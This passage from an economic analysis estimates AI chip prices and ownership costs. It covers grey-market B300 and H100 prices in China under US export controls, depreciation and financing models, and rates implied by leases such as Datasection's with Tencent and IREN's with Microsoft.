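| B300 server | Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000–680,000 in the US |
| B300 server | Early December 2026 | $3 million, out of stock | |

The RTX 6000 Pro is a Blackwell workstation card that start-ups use to run language models. Downing's $2.8 million price is for a B300 "rack", which could hold more than one server, but the later reports give similar prices for a single server.

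The H20 price of about $12,000 is calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI says China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so China bought roughly 1.5 million of them. Epoch AI may have worked out the computing power from an assumed price, in which case this calculation only reproduces that price.

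The H20 was cheap per chip but expensive for its speed. Matching the speed of one H100 took almost seven H20s, which together cost about $82,000, while an H100 cost about $50,000 on the grey market. For training, a company could therefore get more computing for its money from smuggled H100s than from legal H20s. The H20 was a better buy for answering users' questions, which depends more on memory.

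Three large deals in Epoch AI's list support the $50,000 price for H100-class chips. The price works out to about $51,500 per chip for the shipment that the New York Times reported, $50,000 for an order of 2,400 chips, and $47,900 for an order of 4,800. These amounts probably include each chip's share of a server. The manufacturer's price is less certain. It comes to exactly $25,000 per chip in three of Epoch AI's cases and $37,500 in a fourth. The repeated $25,000 figure suggests that Epoch AI assumed it.

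These prices also give a rough idea of what an H800 was worth after legal sales stopped in October 2023. A buyer in 2024 would normally have paid at most the price of an H100, about $50,000, unless they were willing to pay extra to avoid smuggled chips. A company that bought H800s while Nvidia could still sell them probably paid much closer to $25,000. If DeepSeek bought its 2,048 chips then, the grey-market premium did not increase its spending on V3, though it did increase what DeepSeek could have earned by selling the chips.

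### Why the American prices differ

Reuters and the Financial Times reported different US prices for a B300 server. Reuters reported about $550,000 in April, up from $500,000 in late 2025. Two months later, the Financial Times wrote that the server typically sells for about $400,000.

The two prices may be for different machines. The Financial Times's figure is for the DGX B300, a complete system that Nvidia sells under its own name. Reuters describes a server with eight B300s, which could come from any of Nvidia's partners, with different amounts of memory, storage and networking. The prices may also be from different dates. Memory became much more expensive in 2026, so a "typical" price that includes earlier sales would be lower than a current quote.

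The Chinese premium varies considerably depending on which American price is used. In June, the Chinese price of 8 million yuan was about $1.18 million, which is 2.1 times the American price reported by Reuters and 2.9 times the one reported by the Financial Times. In late 2025, the Chinese price of 4 million yuan was about $560,000, which is 12% above an American price of $500,000 and 40% above one of $400,000.

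Reuters' figures are better for tracking the premium in 2026 because they give the American price at two dates from the same sources. They also fit later evidence from Ferreira, who reports that the November price was five to six times the American one. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000.

Another $550,000 figure, in OODA Loop's summary, is the Chinese price from late 2025, converted from 4 million yuan. Readers could easily mistake it for Reuters' American price.

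### How controls can raise the price

Without trade restrictions, a Chinese buyer would pay roughly the foreign price plus shipping and tax, because importers would bring in more servers whenever the Chinese price rose above that. Export controls weaken this limit. As long as smugglers can meet demand, the price settles at the foreign price plus their costs and compensation for the risk of prosecution. Once enforcement prevents them from delivering more, the price can rise until enough buyers drop out for demand to match supply.

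Prices in China are consistent with smugglers still being able to supply the market in late 2025, when the premium on B300s was small, but no longer being able to in 2026.

Legal risk affects buyers as well as sellers. Many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions, according to Reuters' sources. They can rent from a smaller company that takes the risk instead, but that company will want compensation. This moves some demand from buying to renting.

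The lack of a warranty should lower the purchase price, because a careful buyer will pay less for a server that Nvidia refuses to repair, but it raises the cost of using the hardware. If one server in ten fails early and the owner cannot get it repaired, each working server effectively costs 11% more than its purchase price. Nvidia told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled chips was a "dead-end". The company has an interest in saying so, but the lack of support is a real disadvantage.

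Controls on one chip also raise the prices of others. 方 reports that customers who could not find B300s were turning to H200s, H100s and even A100s. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, which the controls also cover, rose by up to 160% in the first half of 2026, and companies were adapting gaming cards to run AI models.

### What can hold the price down

Smuggling lowers prices by adding to the supply. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Even the low end was enough to affect prices. The distributor who saw no shortage in July 2025 said this only three months after the United States restricted the H20.

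Chips already in China still work after a new rule takes effect, and their owners can sell them. Nvidia's inventory could also lower prices, but only if the US and Chinese governments both let it in. Potkin, Mo and Goh report in *China Nvidia GPU Demand Hot Despite Beijing Suppression* that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock in July 2025. By November 2026, Reuters counted about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing let those in, traders who had paid grey-market prices for similar chips could lose a lot of money.

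Chinese chips have so far given buyers only a limited alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in March 2026 for running AI models, but Tom's Hardware says Huawei was making few of them and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Semafor reported in April that some of China's largest technology companies were rushing to buy Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested the chips could perform very well. By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese suppliers, according to 方. That could reduce demand for smuggled Nvidia chips if Huawei and others can deliver enough chips.

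Beijing can lower the price of Nvidia chips by persuading companies not to buy them, or raise it by stopping legal chips at the border, which cuts supply. Buyers then turn to the grey market, as they did in January 2026 when Chinese customs held up H200s that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. Resellers received more enquiries and were charging 50% above the official price. Persuasion seems to have had less effect, as Potkin and colleagues found strong demand for the H20 in 2025 even though Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

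Buyers also have to consider a server's future value. President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is available. If it does, competitors could import a B300 server for a fraction of the $3 million that an earlier buyer paid.

### Did controls cause the rise in 2026?

Reuters' sources attributed the rise in B300 prices to tighter American controls, and also mentioned strong Chinese demand and doubts about H200 imports. Chips became scarcer worldwide during those months, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The table compares Chinese prices with prices elsewhere. The rents are for the H100 and start in October 2025.

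| Price | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server in China | 4 million yuan | 7 million yuan | +75% |
| B300 server in the US | $500,000 | $550,000 | +10% |
| One-year H100 rent outside China | $1.70 an hour | $2.40 an hour | +41% |
| H100 server rent in China | 50,000–60,000 yuan a month | 80,000–90,000 yuan a month, including rack costs | +20% to 30%, as reported |

Relative to the American price, the Chinese price of a B300 server rose by 59% (1.75 ÷ 1.10 = 1.59). This probably overstates the effect of controls, because American prices do not fully reflect a shortage. Manufacturers let customers wait instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. In November, the wait for a new B300 order was 26 to 40 weeks, according to a Taiwanese newspaper that Stan cites.

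Rents react to a shortage more quickly. If the value of a B300 server rose by 41% worldwide, as H100 rents did, the Chinese price rose by only 24% more than that. The H100 is an imperfect proxy for the much newer B300, but 24% is a plausible lower estimate. Between late 2025 and April 2026, Chinese B300 prices therefore rose by about 25% to 60% more than global conditions can explain.

#### Demand in China

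Chinese demand grew unusually fast. Morgan Stanley said that MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen processed six to seven times as many tokens in February and March 2026 as in December. The bank also put Chinese models' share of global token use at 32% in March, up from 5% a year earlier. That is more than a sixfold increase, although Reuters describes it as almost a tripling.

Trade restrictions created the gap between B300 server prices in China and elsewhere, and Chinese demand determined how large it became. If Chinese companies could have imported B300s freely, their extra demand would have lengthened waiting lists and raised prices everywhere. It raised prices much more in China because the restrictions kept servers from moving there.

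#### American enforcement and Chinese customs

China and the United States both restricted supply in early 2026. China began holding H200s at the border in January, and the United States announced the Supermicro charges on 19 March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the grey market came under pressure, so the co-founder's arrest can explain only the later part of the surge. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) overstates the arrest's effect when it says that the surge "traces directly" to it.

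American enforcement affected the B300 more directly than China's customs block, which was aimed at the H200. But the block removed a much cheaper alternative to the B300. Two H200 servers would have cost $440,000 at the official price, less than half the April price of one B300 server, and together would have trained models at almost the same speed. Few companies would have paid 7 million yuan for a B300 server to train models if they could have bought H200s legally. The B300 would still have had an advantage for answering users' questions, because it is very fast at the low-precision arithmetic that this work can use.

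These prices are not enough to determine how much of the increase each government caused, because they cover late 2025 and the end of April but not the months in between. A price from early March, after the customs block but before the arrest, would help to separate the effects.

Prices rose even for the A100, which the United States had restricted since 2022. Most of the A100s on sale were probably already in China, so the crackdown in March can hardly have reduced their number much. The increase must have come mainly from demand, including from customers who could no longer get newer chips.

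#### Why rents rose less than purchase prices

H100 rents rose no faster in China than abroad between October and April, so the new scarcity was mostly in top-end chips for sale, not in computing generally. B300 rents support the same conclusion. In April, a B300 server on a one-year contract rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.29 per GPU-hour before VAT if the quoted rent includes VAT. Compute Desk's average for private B300 deals that month was $4.03, only 6% less, although a B300 server cost almost twice as much to buy in China.

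One likely reason is that the owners had bought their servers earlier, at lower prices. Another is that Chinese companies could still legally rent B300s in other countries, so a Chinese data centre that charged much more would have lost customers. This advantage for customers was shrinking by June, when a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. SMM's quotes for one-year H100 leases were still lower than foreign rents in August, so the advantage had probably shrunk more for some chips and contracts than for others.

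#### The second jump, and the remote-access rule

The price of a B300 server more than doubled again, from about $1.2 million in June to $2.8 million on 9 November. Judging by Reuters' and Ferreira's figures, the US price rose by no more than about a quarter over the same period. The new US rule on renting chips abroad did not cause this jump, because the government announced it a week later, on 16 November.

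Companies may have expected something like it. On 3 November, Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia was telling data centres to sell at least 51% of their services to customers outside China. But that article appeared only six days before Downing's report, and it is unclear what drove prices up over the summer. The cause was not a complete stop in legal supply, because China had let in a limited batch of H200s by late August.

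The autumn prices are hard to justify as an investment. In late November, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. At that rate, an eight-chip server rented around the clock would bring in about $41,000 a month, and its owner would need six years to recover a $3 million purchase price, not counting the cost of power. A buyer at this price would need a stronger reason than rental income, such as data that cannot leave the company's building. Many of the quotes may never have led to a sale.

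Rents after 16 November are better evidence that controls affect prices, because they moved in opposite directions in the two countries. A worldwide change in demand would normally move both the same way. B300 rents in China rose almost 10% between mid-November and early December, while those on Liquid Compute's index fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19.

The rule probably contributed to the fall in American rents as well as the rise in Chinese ones. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that Asian data centres were offering American customers computing power meant for Chinese companies. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were also offering thousands of B300s meant for such data centres. The American rent therefore doesn't show what rents would have been without the rule, and the gap of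 about 18% that opened between the two countries reflects both a shortage in China and extra supply in America. Part of the American fall may also have come before the rule, since the index figures start two weeks earlier.

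## The cost of owning chips: accounting models

To turn a purchase price into an hourly rate, an analyst has to assume how fast the server will lose value, how many hours it will work and the cost of the capital tied up in it. For a B300 server bought in the United States at the April 2026 price of $550,000, plausible assumptions give rates from about $1.60 to more than $7 per GPU-hour.

### From a chip to a cluster

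Cottier and colleagues include the cost of the equipment around each chip. When they know only the price of the bare chip, they multiply it by 1.64 to cover its share of the server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory and links between the chips. They then multiply by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers.

The network factor of 1.23 comes from a cost estimate for Nvidia's standard H100 cluster, in which the network makes up about 19% of the total. One expert put the share at 10% to 20% for A100 clusters, which would make the factor 1.11 to 1.25. The server factor of 1.64 is less certain because it is an average for three older chips, and a cost breakdown of an H100 server implies about 1.4. With its server and network, a $25,000 chip costs $50,430 if the server factor is 1.64 and $43,050 if it is 1.4.

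Starting from the price of a complete server avoids this problem, because only the cost of the network has to be added. A $550,000 B300 server costs $68,750 per chip, or $84,563 with the network.

### Loss of value

The largest cost of owning a new chip is usually its loss in value. In Cottier and colleagues' formula, hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value a year. A new B300 therefore loses $3.11 an hour ($84,563 ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10).

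In their accounts, companies normally use straight-line depreciation instead, which spreads the purchase price evenly over an assumed life. The table shows the average loss in value per hour for the same B300 under each method, assuming the chip is worth nothing at the end of its accounting life.

| Year of use | Formula | Straight line, four years | Straight line, six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.66 | $2.41 | $1.61 |
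| 2 | $1.93 | $2.41 | $1.61 |
| 3 | $1.40 | $2.41 | $1.61 |
| 4 | $1.01 | $2.41 | $1.61 |
| 5 | $0.73 | | $1.61 |
| 6 | $0.53 | | $1.61 |

The first-year figure is lower than $3.11 because the chip loses value more slowly as the year goes on. A short training run on new chips costs almost twice as much under the formula as under six-year straight-line depreciation. After about two years, the formula gives the lower cost. Two analysts who agree on the purchase price and the GPU-hours can therefore reach cost estimates that differ by a factor of two, and the age of the chips determines whose estimate is higher.

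The value of r comes from past growth in 32-bit computing speed per dollar. Training now mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chips have improved faster at those, so old chips could become obsolete sooner than the formula implies. The formula also treats progress as continuous, although Nvidia releases a new generation only every year or two.

Cottier and colleagues tested depreciation rates from 0.10 to 0.18 and found that their cost estimates changed by only −15% to +10% on average. A faster rate lowers an older chip's value at the start of training but increases the share of that value lost during the run. These effects roughly cancel for chips about three years old. Only the second effect applies to new chips, and the same range of rates puts the B300's hourly loss between $2.22 and $4.00.

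### Power, buildings and staff in the two countries

Cottier and colleagues add the cost of electricity, assuming that a GPU server uses 75% of its maximum power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 10% to 25%. They leave out the costs of the building, its staff and financing.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* supplies figures for the building and staff. It compares 400-megawatt data centres and assumes construction costs about $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China. Industrial electricity costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 cents in China. A rack with 72 Blackwell chips draws up to 145 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, and a B300 should draw roughly the same.

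At 75% of that power, plus 11% for overheads, electricity costs about 15 cents per GPU-hour in the United States and 10 cents in China.

The building's cost per GPU-hour depends on how many years it is spread over. Each chip needs about 2.24 kilowatts of capacity, which costs $22,400 to build in the United States and $13,400 in China. ChinaTalk compares costs over three years and counts the full construction cost in that period, which would add $0.85 per GPU-hour in the United States and $0.51 in China. But a building can house several generations of chips, and spreading its cost over 15 years at 10% interest would add much less per GPU-hour.

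| Cost per GPU-hour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| Building, over 15 years | $0.34 | $0.20 |
| Staff | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.54 | $0.31 |

The staff costs assume 500 employees for about 155,000 chips, which ChinaTalk considers a high number of staff.

Cheaper power, construction and labour therefore save about 23 cents an hour in China, which offsets only about a tenth of the extra cost of the hardware. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $1 million in China, and the formula gives a loss of $5.66 an hour at that price, $2.55 more than at the American price.

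### Finance and idle time

A company that buys a chip either pays interest on a loan or gives up the return it could have earned on its own money. At 10% a year, this costs $0.97 per GPU-hour for a new B300 at the American price. The cost is $0.68 at 7% and $1.45 at 15%.

Actual borrowing costs cover about that range. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports rates of 7% to 15% on loans to CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. CoreWeave got the lowest rate on a loan that relied on a contract with Meta, while SpaceX paid 8.28% based on its own credit. Borrowing may become more expensive. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates and that expectations of another rise were growing.

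Loans rarely cover the whole purchase. One of CoreWeave's loans covers 70% of the cost of the chips, and owners usually require a higher return on the other 30% than a lender would charge. SemiAnalysis puts the annual return on most long-term rental projects between 13% and 19%. An overall cost of capital of 10% is therefore a reasonable middle assumption for a large, well-financed company, but too low for a small one.

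Another way to include financing is to calculate the constant hourly income that would repay the purchase price with interest over the hardware's life, like the instalments on a mortgage. The table shows this figure for a B300 with its network, excluding running costs.

| Cost of capital | US price, four years | US price, six years | Chinese price, four years | Chinese price, six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
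| 0% | $2.41 | $1.61 | $4.39 | $2.93 |
| 7% | $2.85 | $2.03 | $5.18 | $3.68 |
| 10% | $3.05 | $2.22 | $5.54 | $4.03 |
| 15% | $3.38 | $2.55 | $6.15 | $4.64 |

Neoclouds' accounts suggest that these figures are realistic. *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), 中财网's summary of a broker's report, puts depreciation at about 50% of their revenue and interest at another 20%. If six-year depreciation of $1.61 an hour is half the revenue from a B300, the revenue is $3.22 an hour and the interest is $0.64. That interest equals about 9.5% a year on a loan covering 70% of the price, within the range of rates on CoreWeave's loans.

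The remaining 30% of revenue, or $0.97 an hour, has to cover power, buildings and staff before there is any profit. If the chips lasted only four years, depreciation would take 75% of revenue, and the 5% left after interest would not cover the running costs. The broker calculates that a project's return falls below its cost of capital if the chips last less than five years or arrive one quarter late.

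#### Hours that nobody uses

These hourly costs assume the chip is always working. The next table accounts for idle time, which raises every cost per working hour except electricity. It uses the formula for the loss of value and a 10% cost of capital.

| Cost per working hour of a new B300 | United States, $550,000 | China, $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $3.11 | $5.66 |
| Finance | $0.97 | $1.76 |
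| Power, building and staff | $0.54 | $0.31 |
| Total if always busy | $4.62 | $7.73 |
| Total if busy 80% of the time | $5.74 | $9.64 |
| Total if busy 60% of the time | $7.60 | $12.82 |

ChinaTalk assumes that chips are in use 80% of the time for training and 40% for answering users. The difference between 80% and 60% use matters more to a developer than the entire cost of power, buildings and staff.

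A cloud company, by contrast, loses money only on hours that no customer has reserved, but these losses may be large. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* calculates from company filings that SpaceX negotiated a price of $5.27 per GPU-hour but earned $2.44 for each hour its chips could have provided. This would fit a fleet that earned money 46% of the time, or a busy one that included many chips SpaceX had installed but not yet handed over to customers.

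### How long chips keep their value

Compute Desk's average private price for a B300 in April 2026 was $4.03 an hour. The formula gives an American owner a total cost of $4.62 an hour, so renting at that price would have lost money. With a six-year life and equal instalments, the cost falls to $2.76 and the same rent is very profitable. The chip's lifetime is therefore the most important assumption, and people in the industry disagree about it. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives seven to nine years for the hardware, six years in company accounts and three years according to critics.

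#### Physical life

The hardware can run longer than six years. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* points out that Microsoft retired its K80, P100 and P40 machines in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched the chips, and its V100 machines after about seven and a half. Google kept its last P100s until September 2026.

Sources agree less about how often chips fail. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives a rate of about 9% a year, based on the training of Meta's Llama 3. Zeoli argues that McNulty misreads the data, because Meta counted interruptions to the training run and most memory errors only require a restart. Staff at an American university computing centre replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Zeoli's distinction is important, but the centre's rates are based on only six replaced cards, two of them H100s.

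Even at those low rates, between 3% and 7% of eight-chip servers would lose a chip each year. Each loss costs a Chinese owner without a warranty more than it costs an American owner.

A chip can lose value quickly and still run for many years. By the formula, a nine-year-old chip has lost about 95% of its value, but it's still worth running if the rent exceeds the cost of power and space. Retirement dates are therefore not enough to determine how much of the purchase price to charge to a training run in the first year.

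#### The case for shorter lives

The blog post *Depreciation* (2025), by an early Nvidia employee, compares AI chips with bitcoin-mining machines. Those machines stayed profitable for an estimated 16 months before more efficient ones replaced them, but mining companies spread the purchase price over five years. The companies therefore recorded only 27% of the price as an expense while the machines were profitable, which made profits look much larger than they were.

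The comparison is imperfect because Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed reward, so every more efficient machine reduces what the old ones earn, whereas demand for AI computing can grow. If it grows faster than the supply of new chips, owners of old chips can keep their customers.

*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) makes a similar argument from rents. SemiAnalysis's composite rental index for the H100 fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, while companies were lengthening the accounting lives of their chips. Feeley concludes that chips lose value faster than their owners repay the loans on them. For a loan like CoreWeave's, the debt and the chip's value could be nearly equal. After two years of a five-year loan for 70% of the price, repaid evenly, the owner would still owe 42% of the price, while a chip that had lost 57% of its value would be worth 43%.

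#### The case for longer lives

Cloud companies reply that customers still want the old chips. A neocloud executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* says that most companies depreciate chips over six years, and that critics who expected owners to throw them away after five were "completely wrong". The executive's company still operates chips it has fully written off. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has A100 contracts that run into 2029.

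Ornn attributes most of the loss in value to new technology, not wear, and argues that an A100 can still be cheaper than a new chip for large batches of non-urgent work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that freely downloadable AI models create demand for older chips, since customers can run these models on any hardware they can rent.

These sources all have an interest in the outcome. Cloud companies report higher profits when they assume chips last longer. Ornn's interest is more mixed because it also benefits from owners' uncertainty. *Investing in Ornn*, by the Ornn investor a16z crypto, lists protection against falling chip values among the products Ornn is building.

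#### What H100 rents show

H100 rental prices can be used to check r without relying on anyone's accounts. Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, SemiAnalysis's composite index fell at a rate equivalent to an r of about 0.18. One-year contract prices fell 43%, equivalent to an r of 0.12. The 0.14 that Cottier and colleagues chose in 2024 lies between these values, so it was a good forecast through October 2025.

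Rents then recovered, and the one-year price in April 2026 was $2.40, only 19% lower than in the second half of 2023. This reduced r for the whole period to about 0.04. SemiAnalysis noted that financial analysts had been criticising six-year depreciation only six months earlier.

An H100 put into service in autumn 2023 and depreciated evenly over six years would have kept 67% of its original book value in October 2025, when its rent had fallen further, to 57% of its starting level. By April 2026 its book value would have dropped to 58%, but its rent had recovered to 81%.

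But this test is too easy to pass. Ignoring interest, a chip that earns the same rent for six years and then becomes worthless loses a sixth of its original value each year, because it has one less year of income ahead of it. If its rent falls, even in step with its book value, its real value falls faster than the accounts show, unless it keeps earning after the sixth year. Six-year straight-line depreciation is therefore accurate only if rents hardly fall or chips keep working well beyond six years. The 2026 shortage made both more likely, but nobody knows how long it will last.

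#### What lenders assume

Lenders lose money if they misjudge how long chips hold their value, so their terms are useful evidence. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation with no resale value at the end. The equipment loans in its December survey must be repaid sooner, within about 4.5 to 4.75 years when the borrower backs them. Loans normally leave a margin between repayment and the end of the equipment's assumed life, so the shorter term does not prove that lenders expect the chips to be worthless by then.

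A lender faces more risk when the customer's contract ends before the loan does. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August. In the loan's final two years, repayment depends on rents that no customer has yet agreed to pay.

Resale prices would be better evidence than any of this, but few large clusters are sold. According to Cape Fear Advisors, some neoclouds' loan agreements forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. McNulty adds that a used cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the engineers who know it still work there, both of which are hard for a lender to check.

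### Do Chinese rents cover the price of a B300?

In April 2026, Pan and colleagues found B300 servers in China selling for about 7 million yuan ($1 million) and renting for up to 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. The highest rent is about $4.85 per GPU-hour, or $4.29 before tax if the quote includes VAT.

Both rents are too low to cover the $5.66 an hour that the server and its network would lose in value under the formula, even before finance and running costs. The instalment method gives a better result for the owner. After $0.31 for power, building and staff, the lower rent leaves $3.98 an hour, just under the $4.03 needed to repay the price over six years at 10%. Buying at 7 million yuan therefore made sense for an owner who could keep the server rented at April's price for six years, though a one-year contract guarantees that price for only the first year.

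Part of the gap may arise because the rent is for a single server without the fast network, in which case the loss of value to compare it with is $4.60 an hour. The $5.66 cost includes the network, and the 1.23 factor used to calculate it applies the grey-market premium to the network too. If Chinese buyers could get the network at the foreign price, the cost would be $5.18.

The purchase price is uncertain too. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经, reports that traders said B300 servers cost 5.5 to 7 million yuan in Shenzhen in April, which puts Reuters' figure at the top of the range. At 5.5 million yuan, the server without its network would lose $3.72 in value an hour, less than either version of the rent. The article also describes a broker who spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal, and a seller who would sell one server only if the buyer ordered about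 eight more for later delivery. However, 190,000 yuan was the highest rent, and a typical one would have been lower.

Many owners had also paid much less than 7 million yuan. A server bought for 4 million yuan in late 2025 would cost about $4.46 an hour, including the network, finance at 10% and running costs. That is between the two versions of the rent. At 190,000 yuan a month, the rent would equal the purchase price after 21 months, compared with 37 months for an owner who paid 7 million. Similarly, Huxiu reported in August that rising hardware prices had shortened investors' payback time across the business to about two years.

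An owner who bought servers cheaply could afford to charge this rent, but that doesn't explain why they would choose to. Anyone who could have sold a server for 7 million yuan gave up that money by renting it out, whatever they had paid. Owners may have been unable to find a buyer at that price, especially as many Chinese companies preferred not to own restricted hardware, or they may have expected the price to keep rising.

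The cost of owning depends heavily on the expected resale price. With finance at 10%, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan in April and received the lower rent would break even if the server and network lost about 13% of their value in the first year, whereas the formula gives a loss of 28%. 雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍* reported in August that the quoted price had risen threefold in half a year. By 10 October traders in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan, so April's buyers had gained far more on paper from the price increase than from rent.

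The length of available contracts may also matter. Renting for three years at 190,000 yuan a month would cost 6.84 million yuan, almost the same as buying the server, and the customer would own nothing at the end. A company that needs a B300 for three years but can only find a one-year lease may therefore prefer to buy, even at a price that a company renting out servers could not justify from rent alone. Longer leases existed by August, when Huxiu described investors locking in terms of three to five years, but there is no published April rent for a B300 on such a term.

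A buyer who counts on reselling takes a risk that the depreciation formula leaves out. The formula lowers the whole $1 million purchase price gradually, as the machine becomes obsolete, but almost half of that price was a premium created by export controls. If the United States had allowed B300 sales to China a year after the purchase and the price had fallen to that of a one-year-old server abroad, about $400,000 by the formula, the owner would have lost $600,000. That is about $8.60 per GPU-hour over the year, roughly twice the rent.

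## What leasing contracts reveal

Companies listed on a stock exchange often announce the large, multi-year rental contracts that price lists and indices miss. Some announcements contain enough detail to calculate the hourly rate:

hourly rate = contract value ÷ (number of chips × hours in the term)

The result is an average over the whole term for reserved hours, not used ones.

### Datasection's leases in Osaka and Sydney

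In July 2025, the Japanese company Datasection agreed to provide 5,000 B200 chips in Osaka Prefecture for three years at $135.342 million a year (Datasection, *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order*, 2025). That is $3.09 per GPU-hour, counting all 8,760 hours in a year.

In October the company signed a second three-year lease with the same customer, for a site in Sydney, at $266 million a year. The customer then asked for B300s instead of B200s. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), from December, gives the new price as $297 million a year plus a one-off setup fee of $74 million. Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives the number of chips as 10,000. The rate is therefore $3.39 per chip-hour, or $3.67 with the setup fee spread over three years.

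The second notice also lists the price of the 1,250 servers as $521 million, or about $417,000 each. This is closer to the Financial Times' US price for a B300 server than to Reuters' figure of $500,000. The annual fee would cover the purchase price in 21 months, not counting the costs of interest, power and the building.

Datasection describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud companies. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), citing people who know the deal, identifies the customer as Tencent. A Barron's report, summarised in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, also names Tencent but relies on one person. Datasection's chief executive would not confirm the name.

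### What these rates leave out

Idle time matters most. If Tencent kept the Sydney chips busy 80% of the time, each working hour would cost $4.59 instead of $3.67.

Advance payments also raise the real price, because the customer is in effect lending money to the supplier. Datasection expected the Sydney customer to pay about $150 million in advance towards the servers. If Tencent got this back evenly through lower bills over three years, its loan would average $75 million. Interest at 10% a year would add about 9 cents per GPU-hour, or less if the advance included the setup fee.

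Both leases let Datasection decide whether to extend the contract for two more years at the same annual fee. It can keep charging Tencent the old price if rents have fallen, or find another customer if they have risen. A customer would normally want a discount for accepting these terms, so a plain three-year lease might have cost more than $3.09.

The contracts also run through an intermediary, NowNaw Japan, and Tencent may pay it more than Datasection receives. Another deal between Datasection and NowNaw suggests how much a reseller earns. Datasection was reselling computing from another company's chips for about $33.2 million a month. When it withdrew in August 2026, NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026). The two companies based this sum on the gross profit Datasection had expected over the remaining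 18 months. Revenue in that period would have been about $598 million, so the expected margin was roughly 6%. NowNaw's own margin could be different.

### Signed contracts and actual payments

The two sides agreed these rates in 2025, and Tencent may have paid something different. MEXC reported in December 2025 that the Osaka site was already running thousands of chips for Tencent. But Datasection said in August 2026 that its projects in Japan, Australia and Thailand, which it had expected to start in stages from July, were late in reaching full operation. Tencent was probably using the other company's chips in the meantime.

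The Japanese project may also have changed. In May 2026, Datasection agreed to buy 5,080 B300s for a site in Inzai, near Tokyo, according to its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026). That is almost the same as the number of B200s planned for Osaka, so the B300s may be for the same lease. If so, Tencent may never pay the $3.09 rate.

Datasection no longer has a building for its Australian project. 日本時事新聞's *データセクション、売上高予想を1622億円から173億円に下げ 最終赤字15億円へ* (2026) reports that talks with the customer about switching to B300s dragged on and delayed the opening. The landlord gave notice on 31 August. Datasection accepted it on 16 November and is now discussing a replacement site or compensation with the landlord. Also on 16 November, it cut its annual revenue forecast by 89%, from 162.2 billion yen to 17.3 billion. The only data-centre project left in the forecast is a foreign one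 that started in October, presumably the one in Thailand.

Datasection's balance of payments received in advance grew by about 15.8 billion yen ($98 million) between April and September, so customers have paid it some money. But an analyst who estimated Tencent's 2026 spending by multiplying its reserved chips by $3.09 or $3.67 an hour would count hours that Tencent mostly did not receive.

### Microsoft's lease from IREN

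In November 2025 the data-centre company IREN agreed to provide Microsoft with GB300s, which combine B300-generation GPUs with Nvidia's central processors. The five-year contract is worth about $9.7 billion and covers 200 megawatts of computing equipment in Texas.

An analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of roughly 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, 200 megawatts would run about 96,000 chips, which gives a rate of $2.31 per chip-hour. If storage, extra networking and spare capacity take a fifth of the power, the number of chips falls to 76,800 and the rate rises to $2.88. IREN is buying the chips and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, according to TechInformed. That is $60,000 to $76,000 per chip, a plausible price for complete systems.

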